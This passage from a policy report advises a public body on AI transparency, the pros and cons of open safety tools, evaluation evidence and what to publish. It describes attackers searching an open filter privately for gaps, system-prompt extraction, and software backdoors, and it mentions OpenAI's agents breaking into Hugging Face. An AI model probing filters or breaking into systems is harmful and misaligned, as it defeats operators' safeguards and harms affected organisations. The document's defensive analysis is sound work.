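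The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores companies on how much they reveal about their main models. The average score was 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed some questions and added companies between the two editions, so the drop is not an exact measure of how companies' behaviour changed.

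Reuel and colleagues found that nearly all published results omit a basic setting. They also recorded who reported each result. Results reported only by the model's own developer made up 15.1% of those for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general benchmarks, but only 0.8% for safety benchmarks. A buyer can therefore find a third-party safety score more easily than third-party evidence of how well an agent works.

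None of the 635 benchmarks had a recorded link to a preregistration, a plan that sets out what the evaluators will measure and how before the work starts. Some plans may exist without appearing in the data. Without a plan, a reader can't tell whether someone ran ten tests and reported the best three.

### The case for openness as a safety measure

Supporters make three main claims, and each has some evidence behind it.

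Openness lets outsiders find faults. In IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*, Justin Boitano of NVIDIA argues that open development lets independent researchers review one another's work and spot blind spots. This has happened with evaluation tools. Batzner and colleagues could trace Pythia's empty answers because HELM's code and files were public, and OpenAI's engineers could examine the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified for the same reason. But finding a fault does not always lead to a repair. OpenAI responded to the faulty tests by giving up the benchmark.

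In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a back door in XZ Utils, a compression library found on most Linux systems. Someone had spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained the library. Distributors withdrew the altered versions before they reached most users. Freund could find the cause because the code was open, but he was investigating a delay. Nobody had caught the back door by reviewing the library, so a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed.

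Supporters also say that open models let people adapt their own defences. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Closed AI tools couldn't tell the defenders from the attackers and blocked the analysis, so Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 actions with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China that it ran on its own computers.

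The incident is a good argument for having a model that nobody else can switch off. It is weaker evidence that open models make the world safer, because a model that will analyze an attack may also help someone build one. A closed provider could remove part of the problem by vetting defenders in advance. NVIDIA uses the incident to argue against restrictions on open models, but it also sells the chips that run them.

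The third claim is that many users can share the work of repair. Shared repair is increasingly needed because AI finds weaknesses so quickly. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, launched an initiative called Akrites to protect critical open-source software. When it launched, Vijoy Pandey of Cisco said that a machine can now do in minutes the work on a vulnerability that used to take an expert weeks, and that maintainers can't be left to cope alone.

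Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance have proposed a similar exchange for AI incidents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced the draft in August. According to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, the exchange would collect incidents and near misses in confidence, inform the people affected, look for controls that fail repeatedly, and publish recommendations. Even this plan for sharing depends on keeping some things private, since few companies would report a near miss if competitors could read about it the next day. The proposal is still a draft and has not yet led to any repairs.

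### Objections and replies

Public code may go unread. Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords from web servers' memory, sat in the encryption library OpenSSL for about two years before researchers found it in 2014. Much of the web relied on OpenSSL, yet it received only about $2,000 a year in donations. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, raises the same worry in IT Brew, asking how anyone can validate work that people do for free. The practical answer is to pay for reviews, which any user of open code can do without the maker's permission. A buyer should still ask who has reviewed the code, and when.

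Developers can also train models to do well on public tests. That is a reason to keep some questions secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the scoring rule or the number of failures.

The objection that openness helps attackers is harder to answer, because someone with a copy of a filter can study it in private. If the filter misses one in 100 rewordings of an attack, an attacker will need 100 tries on average to find a gap, and the body running the assistant will see none of them. The same search on the live assistant would leave about 99 blocked messages in the logs.

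François and colleagues reply by citing CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which reports a general consensus among security specialists that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who will often get the tools anyway. The comparison is limited because a programmer can repair a flaw in ordinary code and protect everyone who installs the update, while a classifier always makes some mistakes, and retraining it replaces some old mistakes with new ones. Protection that depends only on nobody looking closely won't last. An operator can reduce the attacker's advantage by using an open filter with private thresholds and extra rules, and by limiting repeated attempts.

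Finally, attackers can get into a system through the safety tool itself. Part of the XZ back door was in the packages that users downloaded but not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look. In December 2024, attackers put cryptocurrency-mining code into several releases of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package. Test harnesses and scanners are also attractive targets because they often hold passwords for the systems they test.

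Dickson expects more projects to sign their code, which means attaching a cryptographic signature that reveals later tampering. A signature doesn't show that the signer was honest. The person behind the XZ back door was a trusted maintainer who signed releases. Safer file formats also help. Files in some older formats for model weights can run hidden code when opened, whereas Safetensors, developed by Hugging Face, stores only the numbers and a description of them.

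The body can take a few cheap precautions. It should install exact versions and check their hashes, keep a list of every component, and wait a week before installing updates, unless they fix a security problem. It should run test tools on a machine with no access to residents' data or to the live assistant's passwords.

### Who controls the shared infrastructure

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with nearly 40 technology companies on 27 July 2026. The alliance focuses on finding, fixing and disclosing software vulnerabilities and on making agents more secure. NVIDIA's contributions include NOOA, a framework meant to make agents easier to test, trace and audit. The body might use NOOA if its assistant ever becomes an agent, but nothing in the launch announcement would help it check advice about benefits.

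The alliance's founders also want regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports. Three days before the alliance launched, dozens of companies signed a letter backing open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI added their names over the weekend, but Anthropic did not. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*, the signatories conceded that developers lose some control once they release a model's weights, and asked for targeted safeguards instead of broad restrictions.

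NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the outcome. Alliancy's *L'open source peut-il rester souverain sous la coupe de Nvidia ?* reports that the company told American financial regulators in a filing that progress in open models could support demand for its products. A regulator should look for evidence from sources that don't sell chips, though NVIDIA's interest doesn't make its arguments wrong.

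About five weeks after the launch, NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, which had been one of the alliance's first partners. Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) explains that the Foundation sees its role as providing a neutral place where competitors can work together. Neutral governance can stop one company from making all the decisions, but it can't represent the views of organisations that never joined. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a member at the time of the move.

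Both companies had already helped found the Coalition for Secure AI under another non-profit, OASIS. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) also lists NVIDIA as a member. The organisations that coordinate safety tools now duplicate each other's work, as the convening found the tools themselves do.

Hugging Face matters more to the body's daily work because it hosts more than three million models and 500,000 datasets. On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA confirmed that it would buy the company for about $12.9 billion. Less than a year earlier, according to Alliancy, Hugging Face had refused a $500 million investment from NVIDIA because it feared that such a powerful investor could influence its decisions.

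Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting models from every developer and that nobody would need NVIDIA hardware to use the site. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) also reports a concern raised on social media that NVIDIA could keep this promise and still make models run fastest on its own chips.

For safety testing, the conflict of interest is more direct. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* reports that Huang wrote that NVIDIA would help improve Hugging Face's safety and model evaluation. NVIDIA has published more than 500 models there, including guard models, so it would own a site where buyers compare its products with its rivals'. Reuel and colleagues plan to integrate their Evaluation Cards with Hugging Face, and one of the lead authors works there. They have released their code so that others can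 run their own copy, which is a sensible protection whoever owns the site.

NVIDIA expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. American competition officials have asked whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, which relies on two unnamed people. An inquiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing, but a competition authority could turn voluntary promises into binding conditions.

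### When money or priorities change

The promises soon looked less secure because they depended on one executive. Huang resigned in November 2026, and Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported worries that his successor might care less about open models. He returned after eleven days, following White House pressure, according to *NVIDIA-Aktie und die Rückkehr von Jensen Huang*.

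Other kinds of steward have weaknesses of their own.

| Steward | Example | If money runs short | If priorities change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | ROOST, which maintains Osprey and Coop | Maintenance slows or stops | Large funders can steer work towards their own needs |
| Company | NVIDIA, which maintains garak | Managers may drop a tool that earns nothing | A new owner or chief executive can put later versions under a stricter licence |
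| Public body | UK AI Security Institute, which maintains Inspect | A budget cut can end the project | A new government can change the institute's task |

An open licence makes all of these failures less harmful, because users can fork the code, which means copying the last open version and developing it themselves. But they can't copy a hosted service, a set of secret questions or a team of experienced maintainers. If ROOST closed, the body would have to find someone else to fix security flaws in Coop.

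So the type of steward matters less when the body runs a program itself than when it rents a service. Before depending on either, the body should ask how many funders the steward has and who can change the licence. It should also check whether a recommendation comes from the steward's own staff. For example, the convening's proceedings mention ROOST, but this is not an outside endorsement, because ROOST's *Meet Our Team* lists the proceedings' first author, Camille François, as president.

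Company money can still do a lot of good. After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation collected contributions from large technology firms to pay for work on OpenSSL and other neglected projects. The body can also protect itself cheaply by storing copies of the model, filters, datasets and licences it uses, with their hashes, on a disk it controls.

### Evidence for a regulator or buyer

A public test is the easiest evidence to check because anyone can read the questions and repeat the run, so it suits a buyer drawing up a shortlist. It is least informative when a supplier has a strong reason to train for it.

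A hidden test is harder to prepare for, but buyers have to trust whoever holds the questions. They should ask who wrote the test, who paid for it, how many attempts the supplier had, and whether an independent expert has reviewed a sample of the questions. Without those answers, a hidden test from a laboratory friendly to the supplier may be worth less than a public one.

An audit can examine things that neither kind of test covers, such as real conversations, complaints, staff training and whether anyone acts on failures. Suppose an auditor draws 300 answers about rent support at random from the body's logs. If the assistant is right 96% of the time, as claimed, about 12 should be wrong. If the auditor finds 24 wrong, the chance of seeing that many errors at the claimed rate is less than one in 500. The body then has to find out whether the test questions were easier than real ones or the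 assistant has become worse.

The auditor must choose the sample, because an audit proves little if staff pick the conversations. Its value also depends on who appoints and pays the auditor, and on whether the contract lets the auditor publish bad findings. Even a good audit describes the system only as it was at the time of the audit.

A regulator can often demand logs and files by law, but a buyer gets only what the contract allows. For an assistant that could affect people's income, a buyer should ask for public results for comparison, a hidden test on local questions, and a yearly audit of a random sample.

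### What the body should publish and what it may withhold

The body should publish:

- the names and exact versions of the model and filters
- the policy on what the assistant answers, refuses or passes to a person, in English and Portuguese
- the system prompt, since someone will probably extract it anyway (it should never contain passwords)
- the test plan and the limits for serious harms, before testing starts
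- results for each risk and language, including failures, with the margins of error and the settings needed to repeat the run
- the monthly number of refusals and appeals, and how many appeals residents won
- a list of changes and serious incidents
- who paid for the tests and what help suppliers gave
- the official responsible for the assistant, and a deadline for replying to complaints

It has good reasons to keep some other material back.

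| Material | Reason | Who may see it | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | Developers could train on them | The auditor | When the body retires them |
| Residents' conversations | Privacy | Authorised staff and the auditor | Never, apart from statistics |
| Filter thresholds and extra rules | Attackers could plan around them | The auditor | When they are no longer in use |
| Weaknesses not yet repaired | Attackers could use them | The tool's maker and the auditor | After the repair, or after 90 days if residents need a warning |
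| Harmful answers from tests | They could help someone do harm | The auditor | Never in full, but verdicts can be public |

The body should disclose that each withheld item exists, why it is private and who has checked it. It should also publish the hash of the held-out test before running the test.

The body should not withhold a test result because it is embarrassing. If the filter refuses speakers of Brazilian Portuguese more often than other residents, those speakers need to know, and so does the official who can order a correction. A supplier's wish for confidentiality is also a poor reason to withhold results. Before signing the contract, the body can insist on the right to publish its own test results.
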